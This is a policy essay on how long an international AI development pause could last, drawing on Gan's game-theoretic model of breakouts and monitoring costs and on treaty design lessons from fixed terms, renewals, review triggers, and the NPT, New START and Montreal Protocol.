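Racing is worth 1.0, so at month 18 the agreement is only slightly better than racing. The window grows past 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the agreement can't both deter a breakout and be worth more than racing. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections needed.

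### What moves the date

How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, the countries need a window of 3.45 months, and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. After that, the pause is due to end before a breakout could succeed. At double the cost, they need a window of 13.79 months, which is longer than the one they have on the first day, so no agreement is possible.

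Support also ends sooner if the leader is slow to respond. It ends at month 14.8 if the leader takes one month to restart, and at month 10.9 if it takes two. Compute that doubles every three months instead of six also brings the date forward to month 10.9.

The treaty can last longer if it requires the follower to match the leader's safety research and lets inspectors check that it does. In Gan's simulations, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game. Cooperation is then worth about 2.6, so a breakout is less tempting and both governments will pay more to prevent one. The window they need drops to 5.44 months, and the follower's catch-up time does not fall to that until month 25.5. The extra inspections would cancel this benefit if they raised the cost of monitoring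 by more than 27 per cent.

The date also depends on the balance of power. If the leader expects to have 55 per cent of the control after a race, instead of half, the date falls to month 10.8. The follower then has less to gain from an equal pause and more to gain from a breakout, so it needs closer monitoring and is less willing to pay for it.

### Rivals of equal strength

Rivals closer in strength have less time to respond. A follower that copies little and relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader. At the start of the pause, such a follower would catch up in 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind in capability. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country will pay for. Halving the cost would make an agreement possible, but Gan's formula for this case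 implies that the agreement would last only about five months.

If the two countries are also equal in capability, a country that cheats is ahead from its first day of cheating because it has no lead to erase. How long cooperation can last then depends on how large a lead the cheating country needs before its rival can no longer respond effectively. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, the countries can never sustain cooperation at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months of progress, they can sustain it until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

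The same question affects the main example, because Gan uses his model of AI progress to calculate only the follower's breakout. He assumes that a secret advance by the leader would take 12 months to become decisive, however much compute the leader has accumulated. If the leader's programme also speeds up as its compute grows, support ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

### Plan A's five-year pause

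Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Extending his equations past month 36 suggests that cooperation would end at about month 37, even if monitoring cost half the baseline. For cooperation to last almost five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the baseline, and the leader would have to restart as soon as it discovered a breakout.

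These dates don't apply directly to Plan A. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A's begins when AI is near the level of top human experts, where his model ends. Gan also assumes that the follower can secretly run its whole research programme, which grows with its compute. Plan A would put the supply of new chips under joint control and move nearly all existing ones to data centres that the other side could audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the planners expect to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They calculate that a country using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

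If that is right, a five-year pause has time to spare. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects, and Gan's figures give some reason to worry about small ones. His follower does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its compute, yet with the help of diffusion that is enough to overtake a halted leader in a year.

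Much of the disagreement arises because Gan counts a breakout as successful when the cheat passes the leader's frozen position, while Plan A's forecasters ask when the cheat could win outright. Gan simulated a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts and is still first to reach AI that surpasses the top human experts, in month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that a breakout matters in his game only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a state can exploit it before its rival recovers. A government that cares only about who reaches such AI first would have much less to fear from a breakout.

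Plan A could also shorten the window by bringing the two countries closer in capability. They would raise a shared ceiling on capability and make their research public, so neither would have much of a lead for the other to erase. This makes its pause closer to Gan's case of equal rivals, where the length of the window depends on how large a lead has to be to be decisive.

The plan has a safeguard that Gan's game lacks, "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side's newest computers would sit where the other could reach and destroy them. The AI Futures Project proposes this because it worries that compute left unused during a pause is "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast race if the deal collapsed. If the safeguard left a country caught cheating with 0 instead of 1.0, the temptation ξ would fall to ln(3.2/2.5), or about 0.247, the necessary window would fall to 4.4 months,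 and the agreement could last until about month 31. But the injured country would have to be willing to carry out the threat. It would lose computers too, and if that left it with less than the 0.6 it gets by waiting, its rival would have no reason to believe the threat.

The planners are also more optimistic than Gan about the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, each country spends 0.86 of its 1.5 gain on monitoring from the outset. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, give an estimate of single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. That is hard to compare with Gan's units but looks far cheaper than he assumes. However, this cost would grow as the countries built more data centres, whereas Gan holds it fixed.

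Neither figure includes the security risk of letting a rival inspect a country's data centres. Gan notes an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten security, but he leaves that risk out of his game. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the same trade-off among the challenges of checking AI agreements, and Scher and colleagues concede that verification under their treaty could leak sensitive information. A government might therefore refuse inspections even if it could easily afford them.

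### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan describes the dates, including month 18.9, as boundaries that hold only for his inputs, not as forecasts. He says that no evidence guides the values he chose for survival and control.

Gan's result weakens most when he puts the risks from his simulations into his game. They are 2.3 per cent if both countries pause and 80 per cent if both race, instead of 10 and 40 per cent. The agreement then fails at the start because a race is too dangerous. A leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower knows it. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. If Gan instead assumes that full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk, the threat is credible immediately, but the countries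 gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. Changing the length of a full-speed takeoff from 18 to 36 months moves the end of the agreement in his main case only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

In the model, even monitoring strong enough to deter a breakout would fail to stop most of those attempted. At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that deters a breakout would produce a finding about once every 31 months. Inspectors would catch only 32 per cent of breakouts in time, and the rest would succeed. That is enough to make cheating no better than complying, since a 32 per cent chance of a payoff of 1.0 and a 68 per cent chance of 3.2 are together worth about 2.5. But deterrence relies on both governments calculating correctly. If one of them overestimated its chances or valued winning more than its rival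 supposed, it might cheat anyway, and it would probably succeed. Even with the most monitoring the two countries would accept, about half of all breakouts at the start of the pause would succeed. Cutting that to one in ten would take more than three times as much monitoring.

Several simplifications may make the agreement look more durable than it is. Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, so nobody restarts a race over a false alarm. He also leaves out the possibility that a catastrophe happens before a late finding, and that later payoffs are worth less. Either would make late detection deter cheating less, so the agreement would need more monitoring. Even when both of his conditions hold, each country would still race if it expected the other to. Better verification technology would make the agreement more durable, and repeated renewals might too, because they give governments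 a reason to protect future cooperation.

The date is sensitive to Gan's assumptions, but in every case he tried where the compliant country has any time to respond, it has less after two years than at the start. The window shrinks because he assumes that compute keeps growing during the pause. If compute stopped growing, catch-up time would stay constant. This gives the MIRI draft an advantage over a treaty that only pauses training, since the draft's Council could limit how many AI chips are made each year. But better algorithms could shorten the window even with a fixed stock of chips.

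### Reviews that tighten as compute grows

Because the window shrinks, an inspection standard that suits the first year will be too lax in the second. In Gan's main example, the countries need 40 per cent more monitoring after 12 months than at the start, and almost 70 per cent more after 18. Paying for the higher level from the start would waste money while the window was still long. He suggests a detection standard that tightens over time, an earlier date for restarting, or other safeguards.

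Reviews would also have to become more frequent. Suppose the parties met once a year and otherwise left inspections unchanged. A follower that cheated just after the meeting at month 12 would overtake the leader before month 21, and the next meeting would come three months too late. To catch a breakout in time, a review must come early enough for the leader to restart before the follower catches up. By that measure, the parties could wait almost a year for the first review, but would need one about every eight months after the first year and every five after the second.

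Setting those intervals by the number of chips would be safer than setting them by the calendar, because nobody can be sure that compute will double every six months. The 8.61-month window applies to a country with four times its original compute, and the 5.74-month window to one with 16 times. If compute doubled every three months, the countries would reach 16 times the original amount after one year instead of two, and a schedule written in months would be badly out of date.

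The parties should agree on the whole schedule at signing, so that a state preparing a breakout cannot veto the extra inspections when they are most needed.

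## Fixed terms and renewal deadlines

The founders of an agreement can make it permanent or use a time-limited authorisation, which is a permission, restriction or power that lapses on a set date unless the parties renew it. A government that would never give up its largest training runs permanently might give them up for five years. If an incident or an election leads to calls for new terms after two years, the agreement's defenders can tell critics to wait for the renewal date. A permanent agreement has no such date, so critics have more reason to demand changes at once.

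### Terms that nobody would accept for ever

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 used a fixed term to settle a dispute over export quotas. Exporting countries accepted the quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee, and importing countries policed them. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that the dispute would have been intractable if the agreement had no end date. Because it had one, each country could tolerate an unwelcome share for a few years. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The United States, which joined to support Latin American economies during the Cold War, would probably have refused an indefinite commitment.

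Koremenos, a political scientist, formally modeled such bargains in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In the model, states are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains, and they learn this by operating under it. The greater their uncertainty, the more they benefit from limiting the agreement's length and planning a renegotiation. Noise, meaning variation in results unrelated to the agreement, makes a planned renegotiation less useful because the parties learn less from experience. An AI treaty would involve a lot of uncertainty and noise. Two years without an incident might mean that a cap was working or that everyone had been lucky. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos adds that states use finite terms more when they are averse to risk and less when such terms are burdensome.

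To test these ideas, Koremenos drew 234 agreements at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders judged what problems the parties to each agreement faced, and another recorded the agreement's design. The coders found high uncertainty in 60 per cent of the agreements, meaning that shocks could substantially change who gained or that nobody could be sure how the agreement would work in practice. She reports strong support for her prediction that these agreements would be more likely to have end dates.

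End dates are common in international agreements. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, finds them in just over half of the environmental agreements she studied and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. Onderco, in *Networked Nonproliferation*, cites her earlier finding that about half of security treaties have a limited term, averaging five years.

The sample is good evidence of what governments choose when the future is hard to predict, but weaker evidence that their choice works, because nobody can rerun the same treaties without end dates. Koremenos fairly points out that, in judging these treaties, an agreement's expiry may be part of the plan. Cooperation on coffee lasted about 25 years through a series of short agreements, and it ended when the problem had largely gone away.

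The promise of a later renegotiation would reassure states in an AI agreement less than it did coffee exporters. An exporter with a poor quota in 1962 could wait six years for a better one, but a state that lost its position in AI during a five-year term might be unable to regain it.

### Why a long horizon makes the first bargain harder

Patience can stop states from reaching an agreement, even though it helps them keep one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states always have several possible deals and must choose one before they can enforce it. The longer the deal will last, the more reason states have to hold out for a good one.

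In his model, two states choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one, but both would rather have either than none. Each holds out for its preferred deal until one concedes, and every year without an agreement hurts both. They then play a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which each can cheat. The states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect neither deal to be enforceable. If both deals are enforceable, the state that held out longer gets its preferred terms for the life of the agreement.

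Suppose a state gets 1 a year under the deal it prefers and 0 under the other. Going without an agreement costs the two states *c*₁ and *c*₂ a year, and they discount the future at a rate *r*, which is low if they are patient. Unless one of them gives way immediately, the average wait for an agreement is

1/(*r*(*c*₁ + *c*₂)) years.

With costs of 5 each and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the average wait for a deal is one year, and the chance of reaching one within a year is 63 per cent. If the states are more patient, with a discount rate of 5 per cent, the average wait rises to two years and the chance of a deal within a year falls to 39 per cent.

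Fearon extends the result to cooperation that can benefit states only for a limited time. States agree sooner on average when that time is shorter, because they have less to gain by holding out for better terms. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, an extra benefit of 1 unit a year is worth 10 units today if it lasts forever and just under 4 if it lasts five years.

He sees the early Cold War as a contest of this kind. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Both sides expected to deal with each other for decades, which should have favoured cooperation, but they kept up a costly arms race.

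Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested the argument on a random sample of agreements. Those without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Bearce et al. conclude that negotiators can choose between a quicker bargain and a potentially more durable one. Permanent treaties may deal with subjects that are harder to settle for other reasons, so the end date may not explain the whole difference.

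This may not apply to AI, for two reasons. First, the states in Fearon's model have only two deals to choose from, and he acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when they can make offers in between. Second, the gains from cooperation disappear at the model's time limit, whereas most of them would still be available when a compute treaty expired. If negotiators expected the original terms to be the starting point for every renewal, they would fight over them almost as hard as over permanent ones. Even so, the effect is a problem for an open-ended treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

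### Who has to act, and what happens if nobody does

Renewal usually begins when a party raises the matter or when the treaty requires a conference. The governments then decide by the treaty's rule, such as unanimity or a majority vote. Some also need their legislatures' approval, so a president's agreement may not be enough. If the governments don't decide by the deadline, the agreement either lapses or continues by default.

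The default matters a lot because negotiators tend to use all the time they have. Simsek and Yildiz (2014), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, call last-minute agreement one of the most robust regularities in bargaining, and show that it can arise when each side is optimistic about its future bargaining power. Fearon gives the example of the Kennedy Round of trade talks, where the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the US administration's negotiating authority from Congress expired. But a deadline puts little pressure on people who expect an extension, and negotiators in the later Uruguay Round repeatedly let such deadlines pass.

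The default is also what the parties fall back on if they can't agree, and the party that minds it least can hold out longest. In one version of Fearon's model, each state knows how much it loses each year without an agreement, but knows only that its rival's yearly loss is between 1 and 2. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state with a yearly loss of 1.2 will wait 11 years for its preferred deal, while one with a loss of 1.8 will give up after just over a year.

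If a cap on training expires unless the parties renew it, the state best placed to race gains bargaining power as the deadline approaches. It can ask for a higher limit or fewer inspections in return for renewing. If the cap continues by default, states that prefer the existing terms have the advantage, and a state that wants to tighten an outdated limit may be unable to.

### Renewal by consent and renewal by silence

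Suppose an agreement has five-year terms and each renewal is 90 per cent likely. It needs five renewals to last 30 years, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With ten-year terms it would need only two, and the chance would be 81 per cent.

Whether an agreement lapses or continues by default can matter more than the length of its term. Suppose two governments face each renewal, and each government is 95 per cent likely to support it, 4 per cent likely to do nothing because its legislature is deadlocked or busy, and 1 per cent likely to object. If both must consent, each renewal is about 90 per cent likely to succeed, and the agreement has a 60 per cent chance of surviving five renewals. If the agreement continues unless a government objects, each renewal is 98 per cent likely to succeed, and the chance of surviving five is 90 per cent.

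These calculations assume that every renewal has the same, independent chance of success. In practice, some agreements have firmer support than others. If half were certain to be renewed every time and the other half had an 80 per cent chance each time, 90 per cent would still be expected to pass the first renewal, but 66 per cent would be expected to survive all five.

An agreement that continues by default won't lapse through neglect, but members can still end it deliberately. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines earlier treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, for lessons about how an AI agreement might end. After a minimum term of about 14 years, the naval treaty would have continued until any member gave two years' notice, which would end it for everybody. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended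 two years later.

Automatic renewal unless a state objects may also deter states that want a real chance to refuse. A state that signs only because the others will need its consent again in five years would be much less reassured by a clause under which it has to object and take the blame for ending the agreement.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a fixed term because America's European allies insisted on one. The first American draft, in 1965, had an indefinite duration, and the Soviet Union proposed an unlimited one in 1967. According to Onderco, a West German official feared that the treaty would stop German industry from keeping up with modern technology, and Switzerland could hardly conceive of a permanent commitment in such a fast-moving field. The Italian delegate compared such a commitment to an "iron corset" that might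 burst.

Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with each state free to leave on six months' notice. The Soviet Union refused to make leaving that easy, and West Germany wanted a term of only five to ten years. The negotiators settled on 25 years, roughly as long as the nuclear age had then lasted. Under Article X.2, a conference would meet 25 years after the treaty took effect, and a majority of the members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. They could not choose to end the treaty immediately, and the article has no rule for what happens if no option wins a majority.

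By the time the conference met in 1995, the Europeans had dropped their objections. The United States had given its allies military help and security guarantees, and nuclear weapons had lost much of their appeal in countries such as Germany. Opposition now came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries. Critics complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm, and wanted to keep up the pressure by making those powers earn renewal.

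Onderco lists three alternatives to a permanent extension. Under a "green-light" extension, each new period would begin only if a majority voted for it, while under a "red-light" extension it would begin unless a majority voted to stop. A conditional extension would depend on progress towards disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* describes a South African memo that favoured a succession of fixed periods, each needing a positive vote. Other governments backed anything from a single five-year period to repeated periods of 25 years.

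The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995 and ended with what *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) calls a "package deal". The members made the NPT permanent without a vote, after noting that a majority favoured this. As part of the same deal, they strengthened the treaty's regular reviews, adopted principles on disarmament and passed a resolution on the Middle East.

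This is the best example for supporters of fixed terms. Reluctant states joined because the treaty had a fixed term, and 25 years of experience persuaded them to make it permanent. But the states without nuclear weapons then lost their main leverage. They could still complain at the reviews every five years, but they could no longer threaten to withhold renewal if the nuclear powers did not disarm.

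### New START runs out of renewals

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term. The two governments could agree to extend it by up to five years; otherwise it would lapse. They extended it for the full five years in early 2021, shortly before it was due to expire. The US administration did not need the Senate's approval because the treaty already provided for the extension.

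That used up the only renewal the treaty allowed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, accusing the United States of failing to comply, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and did not resume. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

The war in Ukraine and the mutual accusations probably did more damage than the end date, and a permanent treaty might have broken down too. But the drafting meant that the two governments could no longer extend the treaty by a simple exchange of notes, as they had in 2021. A replacement would have needed new negotiations and the support of two-thirds of the US Senate.

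### A popular law that lapsed anyway

Laws with end dates can lapse even when most legislators want to keep them. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or one another. It had broad support from industry and both parties, but Congress did not renew it before its first term of almost ten years ended on 30 September 2025. Government funding ran out the same day, and the law lapsed during the shutdown that followed.

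Six weeks later, Congress revived it in a temporary funding law that kept it in force for 11 weeks, until 30 January 2026. Another funding law in early February extended it to 30 September 2026.

In the original text, Congress had limited the harm by keeping the protections in force for information that companies shared before the law expired. The protections did not cover anything new that companies shared during the lapse. An AI agreement could include a similar clause, so that inspectors' evidence stayed confidential even if the agreement ended while they were still using the evidence.

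### The costs of a known end date

Finke, who proposes a five-year term for an AI agreement, rates fixed terms highly for being easy to verify and well tested, but poorly for accuracy, because the term may end when AI is no safer than it was at signing. Developers who expect the agreement to lapse can also spend its last months preparing to expand. Finke suggests that the parties might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

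A party preparing for an agreement to expire can start cheating before it does, because it has little to lose by breaking the rules of an agreement that is about to end anyway. Fearon plays down this "last-period effect", partly because it can disappear when the players aren't sure which round is the last. A treaty's end date is public, though, so the prospect of renewal is the main deterrent to a last-minute violation.

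The payoffs from the earlier prisoners' dilemma give a rough idea of how likely renewal has to be for a party to comply in the last round. A party got 5 for cheating, 3 a round for mutual compliance and 1 a round after a collapse, with a discount factor of 0.6. If cheating in the last round rules out renewal, cheating is worth 6.5 and complying is worth 4.5 plus three times the chance of renewal, so the party complies only if that chance is at least two-thirds. This assumes that a renewed agreement would last forever. If it might lapse at another end date, the first renewal would have to be more likely still.

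Companies and campaigners also know when an agreement will end, and Finke warns that they could coordinate around that date to influence the governments' decision. A permanent agreement would attract lobbying too, but spread over more years. Supporters can also prepare for a known date, and an industry that has adapted to the limits may by then have less reason to fight them.

Repeated short extensions seem to me harder to defend.

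Short extensions leave too little time to plan, and each one is another chance for the agreement to lapse. If twelve monthly extensions are each 99 per cent likely to succeed, the chance that all of them do is 89 per cent, slightly worse than a single renewal at 90 per cent. Governments use short extensions because they are easier to agree on than a full term, as with the US–China trade truce, which began as a 90-day pause in 2025. A treaty could set a minimum length for extensions, although governments facing a lapse might well ignore it.

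An agreement whose terms expire at different times is less likely to set off a race than one whose terms all expire on the same day. The cap on training might end after five years, the inspections after six and the controls on chip transfers after seven. If a state began a large training run as soon as the cap lapsed, inspectors would still be in place to see it, and its rival would have time to respond. The drawback is that each expiry date invites another round of bargaining and lobbying.

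The parties can also agree to a standstill, which keeps the existing terms in force while they negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union did this informally in 1977, when their five-year Interim Agreement on missiles expired and each said it would keep to the limits during talks on a successor. A standstill protects an agreement from a missed deadline, but it favors whichever party prefers the old terms, since that party can prolong the talks indefinitely. Limiting the standstill to, say, six months would prevent this but would create another deadline.

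Voting on renewal a year before expiry would give a state that wanted to continue more time to prepare if the other side refused. But after a refusal, both sides would spend a year under an agreement they knew was ending, when the temptation to cheat is strongest. Inspections would need to be tightest in that year, so it would help to write the extra inspections into the original agreement.

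## Review triggers that limit what can be reopened

With a review trigger, the parties to an agreement decide in advance which event or measurement will oblige them to reconsider it, and which terms they will then discuss. An end date instead puts every term up for negotiation on the same day. Delcoigne, Rossi and Veenendaal, in *Arms-control treaties*, cite an early example, an Anglo-Portuguese treaty of 1654 under which a fall in the price of goods brought a matching fall in the official rate for them, without anyone having to reopen the rest of the treaty.

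Without such a clause, a state that wants new terms because the world has changed has to rely on general international law, which is strict. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties accepts a change of circumstances as grounds for leaving only if the parties did not foresee it, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks the most likely case for an AI agreement is that an outside state gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Faster progress in AI would be weak grounds because everyone expects it.

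Delcoigne and colleagues, all international lawyers, see review and revision clauses as a middle course between holding states to outdated terms and letting them withdraw. In a review, the parties look for better ways to achieve the treaty's aims, while a revision can change the aims themselves. But calling a meeting a review does little to limit what the parties can change. The Antarctic Treaty provides for a conference to "review the operation of the Treaty", and its members have in practice treated this as a power to revise. Parties that want a limited review have to list the terms it covers.

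### The parts of a trigger

Suppose two states have capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP and worry that better algorithms will make the cap too generous. They might have the treaty's technical body measure every month how much compute a developer needs to match a reference model from the year of signing. When that amount has fallen by half, the governments have 90 days to agree on a new cap, and they may discuss nothing else. The old cap and all inspections continue while they talk. If they miss the deadline, the cap falls by half.

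A complete review trigger specifies six things: what the parties observe, who measures it, the threshold, which terms open, what stays in force meanwhile, and what happens if talks fail. A discontented party can exploit a gap in any of them. If the treaty doesn't specify who measures, each government will bring its own figures. If it doesn't list the terms that open, talks about the cap will spread to inspections and chip exports. If it doesn't keep existing limits in force, a government can begin a larger training run before the talks end.

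The fallback probably matters most, for the same reason the default matters at a renewal deadline. In this example, a state that wants a looser cap gains nothing by stalling, because the cap will tighten anyway.

The threshold also has to leave enough time for talks to finish before another review is triggered. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability halves about every seven and a half months. At sixtyfold, the top of Barnett's range, it halves every two months, so the trigger would go off again before the first talks had ended. Parties that expect progress this fast would do better to adjust the cap by formula and meet only to settle disputes about the measurements.

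### What can set off a review

A date is the easiest trigger to verify. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years, and the two parties to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty held reviews at the same interval. But a scheduled review may come years too late or when there is nothing to discuss. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could hold their first review early if a majority asked for it. That made the date more flexible, but it also meant a majority could trigger a review over any grievance.

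Compute-based triggers start a review when the stock of chips reaches a set level, rather than on a fixed date. They suit inspection standards because, in Gan's model, the growing stock of chips shortens the response window. Inspectors can count declared chips fairly reliably, but the count would miss hidden chips and better algorithms.

Capability is closer to what governments fear. AI companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies, and OpenAI and Microsoft tied parts of their commercial contract to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In the MIRI draft, the technical body can require tests of models trained within the limits, and Scher and colleagues intend the results to show whether the thresholds need revising. A dangerous model trained well under the cap would be direct evidence that the cap was too high. But a developer happy with the current cap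 has a reason to submit models that perform poorly on the tests.

Results also depend on how the test is run. Finke describes a trial in which testers together spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that raised its cap once a system passed the original trial would have raised it for a system that the public could quickly defeat.

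Incidents get more public attention than any measurement, and governments will face demands to respond to them whether or not the treaty mentions them. They are also the easiest trigger to set off on purpose. A trigger based on what non-member states do covers a danger that members cannot remove by complying, but non-members have no duty to disclose what they are building.

No party should be able to set off any review trigger for its own benefit. A state that wants a looser cap may benefit from causing a small incident if the review that follows can loosen the cap as well as tighten it, but it gains nothing if the review can only tighten the cap.

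### Finke's test for lifting a cap

Most proposals to limit AI development expect the limits to end at some point, but their designers have paid little attention to how that would happen. None of the earlier treaties Finke examined set criteria that would end the treaty once they were met. The treaties mainly address what happens if a state wants to leave before the parties have reached their goal.

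He studies what he calls relaxation conditions, which raise a cap on training compute once the parties have met them. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed, that some weaker states have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. He judges each condition by four criteria:

- Accuracy is how well the condition captures whether the parties have dealt with the risks, even when companies or campaigners are trying to manipulate it.
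- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps to act if its own assessment changes.
- Verifiability is whether everyone can tell, from evidence they all trust, that the parties have met the condition.
- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

This is also his order of importance, assuming governments take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments less worried about AI would care more about the last three. Accuracy would matter more if the leading state had a larger lead over the next, provided the leader's main concern was safety.

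Finke then rates seven kinds of condition:

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
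| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | – | High | – | Medium |

(In his text, he calls the precedent for having no condition low, not medium.)

Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. Finke considers asking a council of experts to decide when the risk has fallen far enough, but governments might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious overall. The council could instead judge answers to narrower questions, such as whether developers can explain everything a model produces using concepts people can understand. Nobody has yet turned these questions into a precise test, and Finke doesn't recommend one.

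A global project would let governments balance development against safety research without racing one another. But if the cap could be lifted only once a particular state joined the project, that state could keep the cap in place by staying out.

The absence of incidents looks attractive as a condition for relaxing the cap because governments could use existing liability systems to measure damage, but Finke sees two dangers. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could provoke incidents. The AI Risk Repository, a research database, counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors, so it would be hard to pick out a few staged for political effect. The greater danger is that a period without incidents under the cap is weak evidence about the stronger models that developers would build without it. Finke's high rating for verifiability also seems generous, since he acknowledges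 that investigators may not know whether to blame the AI system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer.

Finke would impose the cap first and write the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would last five years, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose those conditions. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties could not accept any conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. While it was in force, a state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He models this on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members promised in 1985 to study the problem and adopted binding limits two years later. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would have the limits in force during the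 study.

The plan allows for nobody yet knowing when AI will be safe to develop. Its weakness is the fallback, because a state that wanted to escape the cap could reject every proposed condition, refuse the two-year extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that the next phase might need the consent of only some signatories, but this wouldn't help much if the state holding out were China or the United States. If the cap instead stayed in force by default, a state that never wanted it lifted could keep it in place by rejecting every condition.

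### Why open-ended flexibility breeds disputes

Leaving everything open to adjustment can cause problems. The economists Hart and Moore (2008) argue in *Contracts as Reference Points* that people judge what they get against what their contract would have allowed, and tend to feel entitled to the best outcome it permits. Someone who gets less feels unfairly treated and responds by "shading", which means doing the job less well without openly breaking the contract. A flexible contract lets the parties adapt, but it also permits more outcomes and so produces more disappointment.

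Suppose a treaty lets its council set the training cap anywhere from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, and one state wants the highest figure while the other wants the lowest. If the council chooses 10^24, the first state thinks the cap is ten times too low and the second thinks it is ten times too high. If it chooses 10^25, the first is satisfied but the second thinks the cap is a hundred times too high. The two factors always multiply to 100, so no choice can satisfy both states. If a review can only halve or double a cap of 10^24, the two factors multiply to just four. A dissatisfied state might cooperate less fully ("shading"), for example by delaying inspectors' visas or answering their questions as narrowly as possible.

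Hart and Moore were writing about trading relationships, and nobody has shown that governments behave in the same way. In a later laboratory experiment, traders with flexible contracts shaded significantly, and much more than those with rigid contracts. Rigid contracts also prevented some trades altogether, which is the drawback of a narrow range. A review that could only halve the cap once a year, for example, would be useless if algorithms were improving sixtyfold.

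### Adjustments and amendments in the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty's members solved part of this problem by creating a separate procedure for changing certain terms. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol*, they can adjust the figures for how much each listed chemical damages the ozone layer, and the size and timing of cuts in production or consumption. They must base these decisions on the treaty's regular assessments. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and the members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice, according to the notes to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

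An amendment can change more than an adjustment, but it binds only the states that ratify it. The members used both procedures at their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, and the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* lists the results separately. Some adjustments are tiny. In *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, the members lowered one number in the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons from 3.1 to 2.8. They later had to amend the protocol to make figures for global warming adjustable too.

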